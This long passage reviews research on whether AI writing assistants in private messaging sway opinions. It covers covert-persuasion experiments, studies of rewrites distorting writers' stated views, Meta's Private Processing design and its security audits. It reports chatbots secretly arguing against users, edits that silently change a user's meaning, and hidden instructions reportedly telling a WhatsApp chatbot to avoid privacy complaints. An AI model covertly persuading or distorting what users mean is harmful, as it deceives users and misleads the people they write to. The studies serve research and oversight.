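A sceptic can accept all the laboratory results, including the shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found, and still expect little effect on opinion in everyday messaging. Most private messages arrange a time or ask someone to buy milk, so an assistant's bias on rent control seldom affects what it suggests. When politics does come up, the recipient usually knows the sender's views. If a woman has complained to her brother about rent control for ten years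 and one text makes her sound undecided, he will probably assume she was in a hurry, or ask what she means.

People also influence one another a great deal without software. *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people in small group chats adjusted the opinions they stated to fit the dominant view. AI simulated the conversations, and some participants may have changed only what they said. Still, a writer who sees an AI suggestion is also under pressure from people whose approval they want, which may limit the suggestion's effect.

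### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, exposed people to covert influence for far longer than the writing experiments did. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a custom chatbot that argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the same followed by a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

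Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points, but it came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

The estimated covert effect is so small that the true effect could be zero, or two or three times the estimate. If the three groups were equal in size, each would have about 1,050 people, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between groups. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that to 0.026 if those answers had a correlation of, say, 0.8 with their later ones. Even three times the estimate is well below the 0.2 standard deviations that Jakesch and colleagues' biased autocomplete produced in one sitting.

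To apply this result to messaging, it helps to know why the covert chatbot had so little effect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it, since people can't accept a message they never receive. A chatbot that argues only when the policy comes up may have little effect because few users receive its arguments. If the topic came up for one user in ten, to invent a figure, an average shift of 1 point would mean a shift of 10 points among those who received the arguments, so the arguments would be persuasive. If the topic came up every week for everyone, the same average would mean the arguments were barely persuasive.

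Velez and colleagues think survey experiments that assign people to have an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

### Getting people's attention

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that in political persuasion generally, persuading people is the "easy" part and getting their attention is the hard part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have volunteered to read long messages full of information. When one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% responded. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 of the voters targeted.

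Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polls are wrong for many reasons and nobody could detect a one-point effect within a four-point error.

Unlike a campaign chatbot, a writing assistant doesn't have to draw people away from what they are doing, because its suggestions appear in the box where they are already typing. In the logs that Bhat and colleagues analysed, suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a short writing task. Sceptics therefore have to argue that the effect on opinion is small because political messages are rare. A user might see suggestions several times a day, but usually while writing about practical matters such as collecting the children.

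### A chatbot's asides and a sender's own words

People who read a chatbot's remark about economic policy can disagree and move on, but accepting a suggested ending means making the claim to another person under their own name. The eight-week experiment doesn't test cognitive dissonance or self-perception, two of the possible explanations for the shifts in the essay experiments, because both require the writer to use the words. It does suggest that biased arguments don't build up much in people's minds over weeks of reading.

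The chatbot's weak effect is more informative because it had the advantage in other respects, including room to present evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI. When the AI could offer facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points. Without facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Asking the AI to be as brief as possible didn't detectably weaken the effect, but it still wrote 588 words per conversation. The suggestions in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment were about 24 words long, and a smart reply has three or four.

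Length also seems to explain much of AI's advantage over skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters who had practised against it, and found that the AI moved people's views 4.1 points further. In the researchers' first study, the AI had averaged 294 words per reply and debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and a human writing speed, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters but still moved people nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Fairly short messages can evidently persuade when two parties spend a whole conversation on one issue.

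People may also resist a chatbot less than a friend. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought their partner was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. A man who gets a text about rent control that his sister wrote with AI help thinks the words are hers, so he should be readier to argue.

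But the recipient also can't discount the message as coming from a biased machine. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. A recipient can discount a message this way only if he knows which model he is dealing with.

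The eight-week result therefore applies fairly well to people who read an assistant's suggestions and ignore them. It is weaker evidence about people who send the suggested words, and it provides no evidence about the people who receive those messages.

### Models without instructions to persuade

The researchers gave both the covert and the open chatbot a side to argue. Many writing assistants have no such instruction, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that this difference matters. Models told to argue for a position moved people towards it, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. The estimate for informational conversations was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance was worth finding. The gun-policy assistant that Argyle and colleagues tested, which was told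 to improve tone, also left people's policy views unchanged.

On the other side, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with a language model shifted opinions relative to a control group, even when the model had no explicit instruction to persuade. So leaving out that instruction doesn't guarantee that opinions won't change, although a spoken conversation involves far more exposure than a line of suggested text.

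### How often people use AI for personal messages

In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, 8% of conversations involved generating personal writing or communication, and 10.6% involved editing or critiquing text the user supplied. Estimating the effect on opinion requires knowing what share of people's private messages involves AI, which these figures don't measure.

Surveys of Americans from 2026 suggest that use of AI for writing is growing but still far from universal. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adults, 20% said they had used AI to write an email and 52% said they wouldn't consider it. According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share who never use AI for any kind of writing fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, and the share who use it at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. In another YouGov poll, 28% said they would definitely or probably let AI handle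 and reply to their calls and messages without human oversight.

YouGov found that 74% of Americans write text messages every day, while Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts daily chatbot users at about a quarter of adults. People probably still write most private messages themselves. But surveys of this kind are likely to miss the tools built into phones, because someone who taps a suggested reply like "Sounds good!" may not think of it as using AI to write, and so wouldn't mention it.

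### How long the shifts last

Changes of opinion after a conversation with AI fade, but they can last for weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate shift remained a month after people had discussed a political issue with GPT-4o. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that a conversation with AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, with effects that persisted for a month. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI that argued against people's beliefs made them less confident in those beliefs for up to 21 days, but an AI that argued for their beliefs didn't make them more confident.

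If 40% of a shift in opinion survived each month, about 6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) would be left after three months. The favourable assistant in the social media experiment raised the share of people who thought social media good for society by 10 points, so less than 1 point would remain. This estimate may be too low, since what remains of a shift could fade more slowly than the part already lost.

An assistant keeps making suggestions, though. If it adds the same shift *s* every month while 40% of the existing total survives, the total approaches a limit:

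s + 0.4s + 0.16s + … = s ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67s

Constant use would keep the shift from disappearing, but the total would stay below twice what a single month produces. This may be one reason eight weeks of covert argument had so little effect.

The follow-ups all concern conversations with a chatbot. Someone who has sent a view to a relative might hold it for longer, or might drop it at the first reply.

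### A small average across millions of people

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people have a leaning assistant, how often they write about the issue, and how much each exposure moves them:

average shift = share of people with a leaning assistant × messages per person × share of messages on the issue × lasting shift per message

The numbers in this example are invented. Before a referendum, 30% of voters use an assistant that leans towards "yes". Each writes 1,000 messages with its suggestions on screen, and two of those messages (0.2%) are about the referendum. Each of the two raises support for "yes" among these users by 0.1 percentage points, and the effect lasts until the vote. The average shift across all voters is 0.3 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.06 points. Among 50 million voters, that's 30,000 people.

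The table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their middle values. The ranges are also invented, but they are wider where less is known.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Resulting average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters with a leaning assistant | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.02 to 0.12 points |
| Share of their messages on the issue | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.015 to 0.24 points |
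| Lasting shift per message | 0.001 points | 0.1 points | 1 point | 0.0006 to 0.6 points |

The result depends most on the lasting shift per message, which changes the number of people who change sides from 300 at the low end of its range to 300,000 at the high end. Companies can count their users, and surveys could estimate how often people write about politics, but none of the experiments described so far measured how one suggested sentence affects an opinion weeks later. The multiplication also assumes that the second message has as much effect as the first, which the eight-week experiment gives some reason to doubt.

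An average effect of 0.06 points is far too small for an opinion poll to detect. It could still decide a very close vote, because switching 30,000 people from "no" to "yes" changes the margin by 60,000.

Friends and relatives change many more minds than AI assistants do. Suppose they lead 2.5 million voters to switch, each independently and with an equal chance of going either way. The switches would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net shift of about 1,600 people, the square root of 2.5 million. An assistant that moved 30,000 people in the same direction would affect the result much more. The actual contrast is less extreme because the switches aren't independent, as the same news and parties influence many friends at once.

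The effects of different assistants can also cancel out. If half of the assistants that lean towards an answer favoured "yes" and half favoured "no" equally strongly, the average shift in opinion would be about zero, even if they changed many individual messages. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued against whatever each user believed, so in a divided population it would push people in both directions.

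### The missing field experiment

A direct test would put an assistant into a messaging app that people already use. Researchers could recruit pairs who write to each other regularly, with the consent of both, and assign each pair at random to one of three conditions. One person would have no assistant, an assistant with balanced suggestions on a chosen issue, or an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The other person would never have an assistant, so changes in that person's opinions would show whether the one-sided suggestions had influenced the recipient.

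Both people would answer surveys before the start and after one, three and six months, with questions about the chosen issue hidden among unrelated ones. Halfway through, the researchers could switch off the assistant for a random half of those who had it and see how quickly any effect faded.

Small effects require a very large experiment. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

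n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

In this formula, *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. For an effect of 0.05, a quarter of the shift in the social media experiment, *n* is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05², or about 6,300 people per group. Because the formula squares *d*, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. Detecting the effect of 0.034 from the eight-week experiment would take about 13,600 people per group.

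A study that combines both partners' answers needs even more people. People tend to agree with their friends and relatives, so a second answer from the same pair adds less information than one from a stranger. If partners' opinions have a correlation of 0.3, each group needs 1.3 times as many people, or about 8,200. Studying recipients separately would take at least 6,300 pairs per group, and probably more, since the effect on them is likely to be smaller.

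Measuring opinions beforehand reduces the sample needed. If first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 6,300 people to about 2,300. But some people will drop out over six months, and others will use a different app or paste in text from a chatbot. If members of the control group use AI elsewhere, the groups become more alike and the experiment underestimates the effect.

Even a perfect version would measure the effect of having the assistant, not of any one sentence it suggested. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates the difference with the example of a therapist and an internet troll who are both randomly assigned to an uncivil chatbot. The therapist soon calms the conversation down, while the troll responds with an insult and makes it worse. Although the chatbot was assigned at random, each person's personality helped shape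 the conversation that followed.

Messages raise the same problem, because autocomplete bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. If people who accepted a suggested sentence about keeping families in their neighbourhoods later support rent control, they may already have been leaning towards supporting it when they began to type.

To isolate the effect of the suggested sentence, the app would have to choose at random, at the moment of writing, whether to show it or an alternative. Researchers would then compare everyone who could have seen it, including those who rejected it. The result would still include the effects of everything the sentence set off, such as the brother's reply and the argument that followed. The effect of having the assistant is more useful than the effect of one sentence to a regulator deciding whether apps should switch these tools on by default.

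## Whether senders notice when an assistant changes their meaning

Nearly all the tools described so far send a message only after the sender approves it. An assistant can therefore steer people only towards messages they endorse, provided they read what it writes and correct whatever they don't mean. If they don't make those corrections, their approval is weak evidence of what they think.

Suppose the woman texting her brother types "not sure rent control works tbh", and a rewriting tool returns "I have serious doubts about whether rent control works." She sends the new version. She may have compared the two and decided that the second is what she meant. She may have noticed that it sounds more hostile to rent control but accepted it because it also sounds better. Or she may have seen a decent sentence on the right subject and sent it without comparing the two. To tell these cases apart,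 a researcher needs to know what she wrote, what she accepted, and how a reader interprets each.

### Writers who approved an AI version of their opinions

The evidence here comes from five studies by Röttger, Hackenburg, Kirk and Summerfield, reported in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political propositions by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons as bullet points, and then writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote a new paragraph. Participants had to edit the new paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

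Writers edited the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience is unlikely to explain their preference for the AI's version, since they had already written a paragraph themselves. In just over half the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

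The writers may have left the text alone because the model had expressed what they had struggled to put into words. Their satisfaction with the text is not enough to establish whether it had.

### What readers made of the same writers

Another 10,017 people each read ten paragraphs and rated them on 29 attributes, such as the writer's stance, mood and likely education. Nobody told them that AI might be involved. The main comparison left out cases where writers had preferred their own paragraph, because in real life they would probably have sent it.

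When writers used AI, readers rated them 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry than the same writers without it. Readers also found their paragraphs clearer and far more informative, and thought the writers better educated. The odds of a higher rating for education were about five times as high with AI.

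Röttger and colleagues also compared the readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves, such as how confident they were. On average, the impressions were less accurate when AI had helped. This is strong evidence that the model had not simply found better words for the writers' views, though it may have represented some writers better.

The choice of model made almost no difference to the average size of the distortion. What the writer had supplied mattered much more.

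| What the model received | Average change in readers' impressions | Closest feature in a messaging app |
|---|---|---|
| A number showing agreement | 10.5 points | A reply drafted from a very short instruction |
| Bullet points | 10.2 points | A reply drafted from notes |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 points | A rewriting tool |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 points | A rewriting tool |

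These are averages over the 20 impressions that readers rated from 0 to 100. Giving the model a finished draft roughly halved the distortion. With bullet points, the distortion was only slightly lower than with a single number, even though the bullet points contained the writer's actual reasons. Giving an assistant a few notes may therefore not keep the message close to what the sender would have written.

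The AI also made writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs sounded unusually hesitant gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded very confident gained only 2.6. In a private message, hesitation can be what the sender wants to convey. If a man asks his partner whether they should move to another city and the rewrite removes his doubts, she may think he has made up his mind.

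### Warnings, instructions and a choice of drafts

On a scale from 0 to 100, writers' average tolerance was 81 for AI that made their writing clearer and 35 for AI that made their political opinions seem more extreme. Yet they routinely approved text that was clearer but made their opinions seem more extreme. They may not have known that AI could distort their opinions, or they may have accepted the distortion to get better prose.

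To test this, the researchers repeated the task with 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up disclaimer before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose a version. Depending on the group, the disclaimer mentioned changes that people disliked, changes they welcomed, or both. None of the disclaimers reliably affected how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own. Warnings about biased autocomplete had failed in a similar way.

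Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk probably isn't why people prefer AI text. That seems right, but a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate without noticing which phrase has exaggerated their view. A disclaimer that highlighted "serious doubts" beside the original "not sure" might work better. The groups were also fairly small, at 154 to 185 writers each, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

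In the third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, the researchers tried to fix the problem in the model. They focused on extremity and had the AI work only from bullet points, where the effect had been strongest. Without a fix, the AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

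The other remedy produced several drafts and picked the one that seemed closest to the writer in strength of opinion. It relied on two reward models, which are models trained to predict how people will rate something. One predicted the stance that readers would see in each AI draft. The other used the bullet points to predict the stance they would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. With 50 as the neutral midpoint, the system calculated how much more extreme each draft was:

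δ = |predicted stance of the draft − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own text − 50|

It then multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if the draft was more extreme than the writer, or by 0.448 if it was more moderate, and chose the draft with the lowest result. The weights reflect how many writers in the main study had objected to a change in each direction.

Suppose the writer's own text would come across as 70 and the AI produces drafts at 85, 74 and 62. Their values of δ are 15, 4 and −8, which give penalties of about 10.3, 2.8 and 3.6, so the system picks the draft at 74. However, a draft at 30 would get a penalty of zero even though it argues for the other side, because it is as far from neutral as the writer's text. This should be rare when the model has the writer's own reasons, but a messaging app that used this method would need a separate check for it.

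Choosing among drafts reduced the extremity effect by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% when the researchers did nothing about extremity. A company that makes its assistant more faithful in this way could lose users to one that doesn't.

### Why clearer writing also sounds more extreme

The drafts that made writers seem less extreme also made them seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the usual AI drafts did. Writers had welcomed the usual drafts' improvements in those three qualities, which probably explains why they liked the new drafts less.

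Readers don't judge a writer's extremity, confidence and clarity separately. Across the paragraphs, the extremity of a writer's opinion correlated with how confident (0.60) and how clear (0.52) the writer seemed. The more strongly an impression correlated with extremity, the more it weakened when the system selected moderate drafts.

For example, an assistant may shorten "I suppose rent control might help some people, though I don't really know" to "Rent control helps people stay in their homes." The new sentence is clearer because it is shorter and makes one claim. It also sounds more confident and more strongly in favour of rent control, because the words that made the original hard to follow also expressed the sender's doubt.

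A message can be both clear and moderate, such as "I'm undecided about rent control because it would help my neighbours but might put landlords off." The system in the third study chose among drafts written by an ordinary model, so it could only select a sentence like this if one of the drafts contained it. A model trained from the start to express doubt clearly might do better, but the study didn't test one.

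### What the changes do to the reader

In the fourth study, 802 readers played a trust game like the one Purcell and colleagues used. They decided how much of a 20-pence allowance to send to the writer of a paragraph they had just read. Readers gave 1.56 pence more to writers whose paragraphs AI had helped write. The difference was 0.58 pence when the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer only slightly, and 2.49 pence when it had changed them a lot.

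In the fifth study, which measured persuasion, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph on each. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones did. This advantage also depended on how distorted the paragraphs were. It was 2.87 points for the most distorted and undetectable for the least distorted.

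The researchers didn't assign distortion at random, so the results don't show that distortion itself wins trust and changes minds. They took the 200 pairs of paragraphs that differed most in readers' ratings and the 200 that differed least. AI changes weak writing more than strong writing, so the first set probably contained worse human-written paragraphs, and part of the gap may come from readers distrusting bad prose.

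The reason may not matter much to the person receiving a message. The woman's brother would trust her argument more, and be more persuaded by it, than if she had sent her own words.

The extra trust may not extend to every kind of message. In Purcell and colleagues' game, where writers asked a stranger directly for trust, those who had AI help were trusted no more than those who wrote alone. Readers in the newer study judged people from their written political opinions, and a well-argued paragraph may be better evidence of competence than a well-worded request is of honesty.

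### When the user asks only for corrections

A cautious sender might write the whole message and ask the assistant only to fix the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students had written and revised the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers had a record of how people improve their own drafts. Three models then revised the same first drafts, with instructions ranging from general improvement to minimal edits or grammar corrections alone.

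The students had made small changes that took their essays in different directions. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models made larger changes and moved the essays in a common direction, cutting pronouns by 31% to 56% and using at least 40% more adjectives.

One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This contradicted the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which Haiku kept but without the "perhaps". Someone checking for misplaced commas could easily miss these changes because the corrected sentence has the same structure as the original.

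The models had also received an expert's comments on each draft, which may have encouraged them to go beyond grammar. But the emotional wording changed even more without the comments. A more serious problem is that the main measure was the distance between texts in a numerical representation of meaning, and a change of style can increase that distance even when the writer's position stays the same. An example shows that a grammar check can reverse an argument, but the measure doesn't show how often this happens.

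In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. About half of those 55 relied on it heavily. These heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied as people who wrote alone. This suggests that some people notice a change and approve the text anyway.

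The heavy users' essays were also 69% more likely to take a neutral position, which seems to conflict with the finding that AI makes writers sound more extreme. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that simple agreement often became strong agreement after one AI had argued for it and another had read the argument. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the model in those studies was always given the writer's position, whereas someone writing about money could ask for an essay without saying what they thought. People writing about money also chose how heavily to use the model, so the heavy users may have been more undecided to begin with.

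If that explanation is right, whether an assistant understates or overstates the sender's view in a private message depends on the request. An assistant told to "reply to my brother about rent control" could make a convinced opponent sound undecided, while one told to "tell him I'm slightly against it" could make a mild opponent sound firm. A sender who checks only for exaggeration would miss the understatement.

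*Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that models' rewrites of personal stories had fewer markers of events, more looking back on them, and general interpretation in place of explicit reasons. This happened whether the models were told to "improve" the text or just "rewrite" it. In an invented example, "he didn't ring, so I sat in the car and cried" might become "It was a difficult evening and I felt let down." A friend would respond differently to the second version, even though it isn't false.

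### Editing as you go

People might correct autocomplete more often than a finished paragraph, because it offers a few words at a time instead of a whole text to accept or reject. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found that they did. The researchers asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and the rest had suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

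Participants who received suggestions accepted only 12% of them and dismissed most of the others within half a second. Indians and Americans each changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in roughly 60% of tasks. That is much more editing than in the political study, although making one edit among many suggestions is an easier threshold to reach.

Rejecting and correcting suggestions didn't preserve people's own styles. AI text still made up about half of the Indians' writing and 42% of the Americans'. The two groups' essays became more similar, mainly because the Indians' writing moved towards the way Americans wrote without AI. Better grammar doesn't explain this, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

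The leave request was the task closest to a private message, and it contained no festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country. A simple classifier correctly identified whether an Indian or an American had written the email 83% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% when they had AI suggestions. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. The 60% figure is uncertain because it comes from just 65 emails, but the drop is large.

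The essays show what people lost by using suggestions. Someone writing without them described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. An essay written with suggestions also mentioned lamps, but filled out the description with family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth". It contained no errors for the writer to correct. An assistant can leave out what makes a message personal without suggesting anything its user would reject.

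The interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest another reason editing fails to catch such changes. One participant said that after about four sentences they had begun accepting suggestions without reading them in full. Another deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, but kept the rest of the claim. This person reasoned that the AI had not influenced them because they had rejected some of its suggestions, and the same reasoning makes an approval button look like a safeguard.

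### From opinions for strangers to messages for friends

The political writers were addressing nobody in particular, and misrepresenting themselves had no consequences for them. People may take more care when a message could hurt someone they know. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people write emails for awkward situations, such as ending a collaboration or asking for a pay rise. One always replaced the model's "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting, and another routinely cut its long explanations. A third wanted separate control over where the email expressed frustration, sadness and apology.

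These participants did notice when the tone was wrong. But the researchers had recruited people who were attentive to tone, and the emails averaged about 200 words and took eight to ten minutes. Few people spend that long on a routine text. The participants also found it hard to give the model enough context. One called the recipient a best friend but didn't explain their history, and got a draft that missed the intended tone.

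Changes to short messages may be easier or harder to notice. A sender can check ten words at a glance, and a tool has less room to add opinions or sound scholarly. But the political writers had all just set out their own views in full, so they could compare the AI's version with what they had written. Someone who taps a drafted reply may never have thought of their own wording, and would have even less reason to notice a change.

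Friends and relatives can judge a message using what they already know about the sender. The brother knows how educated his sister is, so a polished text won't change his mind about that. He may also know that she has no strong views on housing. The shifts in apparent education, income and general political outlook should therefore be much smaller between people who are close. The extra trust should be smaller too, because readers in the experiment based it on one paragraph by a stranger.

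The recipient might recognise that the words aren't the sender's, though the evidence is mixed. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on a person's messages passed as human in 44% of blind chats, compared with 25% for the best model given only instructions. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of one of the researchers from ten years of messages, then had 20 friends and colleagues chat with the researcher and the imitation at once. Participants picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, too close to chance to show that they could tell the difference. However, they couldn't ask the personal questions that a friend could normally use to find out. Generic rewrites are probably easier to spot than these imitations, but recognising that software helped doesn't tell the recipient what the sender originally meant.

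Knowing someone well helps least in judging what they feel at the moment. A friend of ten years may have only the message to show whether a third cancelled dinner has annoyed the sender. The political study found that AI made people seem friendlier and less angry. That finding is a better guide to private messages than the one about extremity, because feelings change from day to day and even close friends have to infer them.

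Senders are also poor judges of how much a friend will infer. In work by Kruger and colleagues, described in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, people often misread the tone of emails, even from someone they knew, and senders were typically too confident that their meaning had come across. Carter, Epley and colleagues (2011), in *The Closeness-Communication Bias*, found that people using an ambiguous phrase overestimated how well they had conveyed their meaning more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. With someone close, people "let down their guard" because they expected the other person to see things as they did.

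Neither experiment involved AI, but the same mistake would make it harder for senders to notice that a suggested message is softer than what they meant. Someone who is annoyed about the dinner may think the suggested "No worries, another time!" sounds annoyed when it doesn't, and send it believing that an old friend will notice the annoyance too.

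## Whether outsiders can detect steering in private messages

If senders let altered messages through, someone else might detect a slant by looking at many messages, because a slant too small to notice in one message can show up in an average. For example, a woman can't tell from one text to her brother whether her rewriting tool is biased against rent control, but a researcher who compared what 10,000 people typed with what the tool gave back probably could.

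Researchers already audit public feeds by opening accounts, then recording and counting the posts that appear. Each step is harder in a private chat. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage use end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone outside a conversation, including the company that carries it, from reading it. An on-device model, which runs on the user's own phone or computer, may leave no record on any server. Suggestions based on a user's own chats also differ from person to person, so the suggestions one person sees are a poor guide to what others see.

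The sent message usually carries no trace of AI either. Even if the brother handed over his phone, researchers would see only his sister's final texts, not her drafts or the suggestions she rejected.

### Confidentiality, code and behaviour

An outsider may want to know who can read a message, which software processed it, and what that software tends to write. Companies have worked mostly on the first two questions.

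Suppose a rewriting tool has a hidden instruction to soften any criticism of landlords. The tool could run on a server that no employee can look into, and a user's phone could confirm that the server was running exactly the software the company had approved. The tool would still soften the user's criticism of landlords, even though both security guarantees held.

In *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*, Ofonagoro (2026) reported a case of hidden instructions of this general kind at WhatsApp itself. The case involved a chatbot rather than the rewriting tool, but both depend on instructions that users don't normally see.

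### One rewriting request through WhatsApp

WhatsApp's Writing Help runs on a system called Private Processing, which Meta explains in its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026). Suppose the woman types "not sure rent control works tbh" and asks for a more professional version.

Her phone first needs an anonymous credential, a token that proves the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose. Meta gives each phone a limited number of tokens, which stops anyone from flooding the system. Cryptography prevents Meta from linking a token it issued to the request that later uses it.

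The phone then connects through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but can't decrypt the request. It passes the request to Meta without the address, so Meta can see that someone has asked for help but can't see who.

Meta's server has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts this area's memory, so the people who run the server shouldn't be able to read it.

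Before the phone sends the draft, it requests an attestation, a signed proof of which code is running. The processor calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file. It signs the hash with a key unique to that chip, and the chip's manufacturer, AMD, certifies the key. The phone checks the signature and confirms that Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, has recorded the hash in a log. It also checks for a random number it sent at the start, so nobody can reuse an old proof. If any check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending the draft.

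If the checks pass, the phone sends the draft in a form that only the protected server can decrypt. The language model rewrites it, and the server encrypts the result and sends it back. According to Meta, the server writes nothing to storage and loses access to the messages when the session ends.

| Who | What they learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fastly | The phone's internet address | The draft and the rewrite |
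| Meta's staff | That a genuine WhatsApp app made a request | Who made it and what it contained |
| The protected server | The draft, and the conversation if the feature needs it | The sender's account, unless the text gives it away |
| Cloudflare | The hashes of Meta's software, models and prompts | Anything about users' messages |

Because this design hides the user's identity from the server, Meta would find it hard to target one person with slanted rewrites. It could in principle still treat countries differently, because requests for message summaries include the phone's country setting. The app on the phone can also identify its user, and its source code isn't public.

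### What two security firms found

Meta hired the security firms NCC Group and Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing, and both teams could read the source code. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's review. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes Trail of Bits' review.

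| | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 115 person-days | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days checking fixes |
| High severity | 0 | 8 |
| Medium severity | 3 | 4 |
| Low severity | 14 | 4 |
| Informational | 4 | 12 |
| Outcome | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved |

Each firm graded severity in its own way, so the counts don't mean that Trail of Bits reviewed a worse system. Some of their findings also overlap. For example, both firms found that the phone did not properly check whether a proof was recent.

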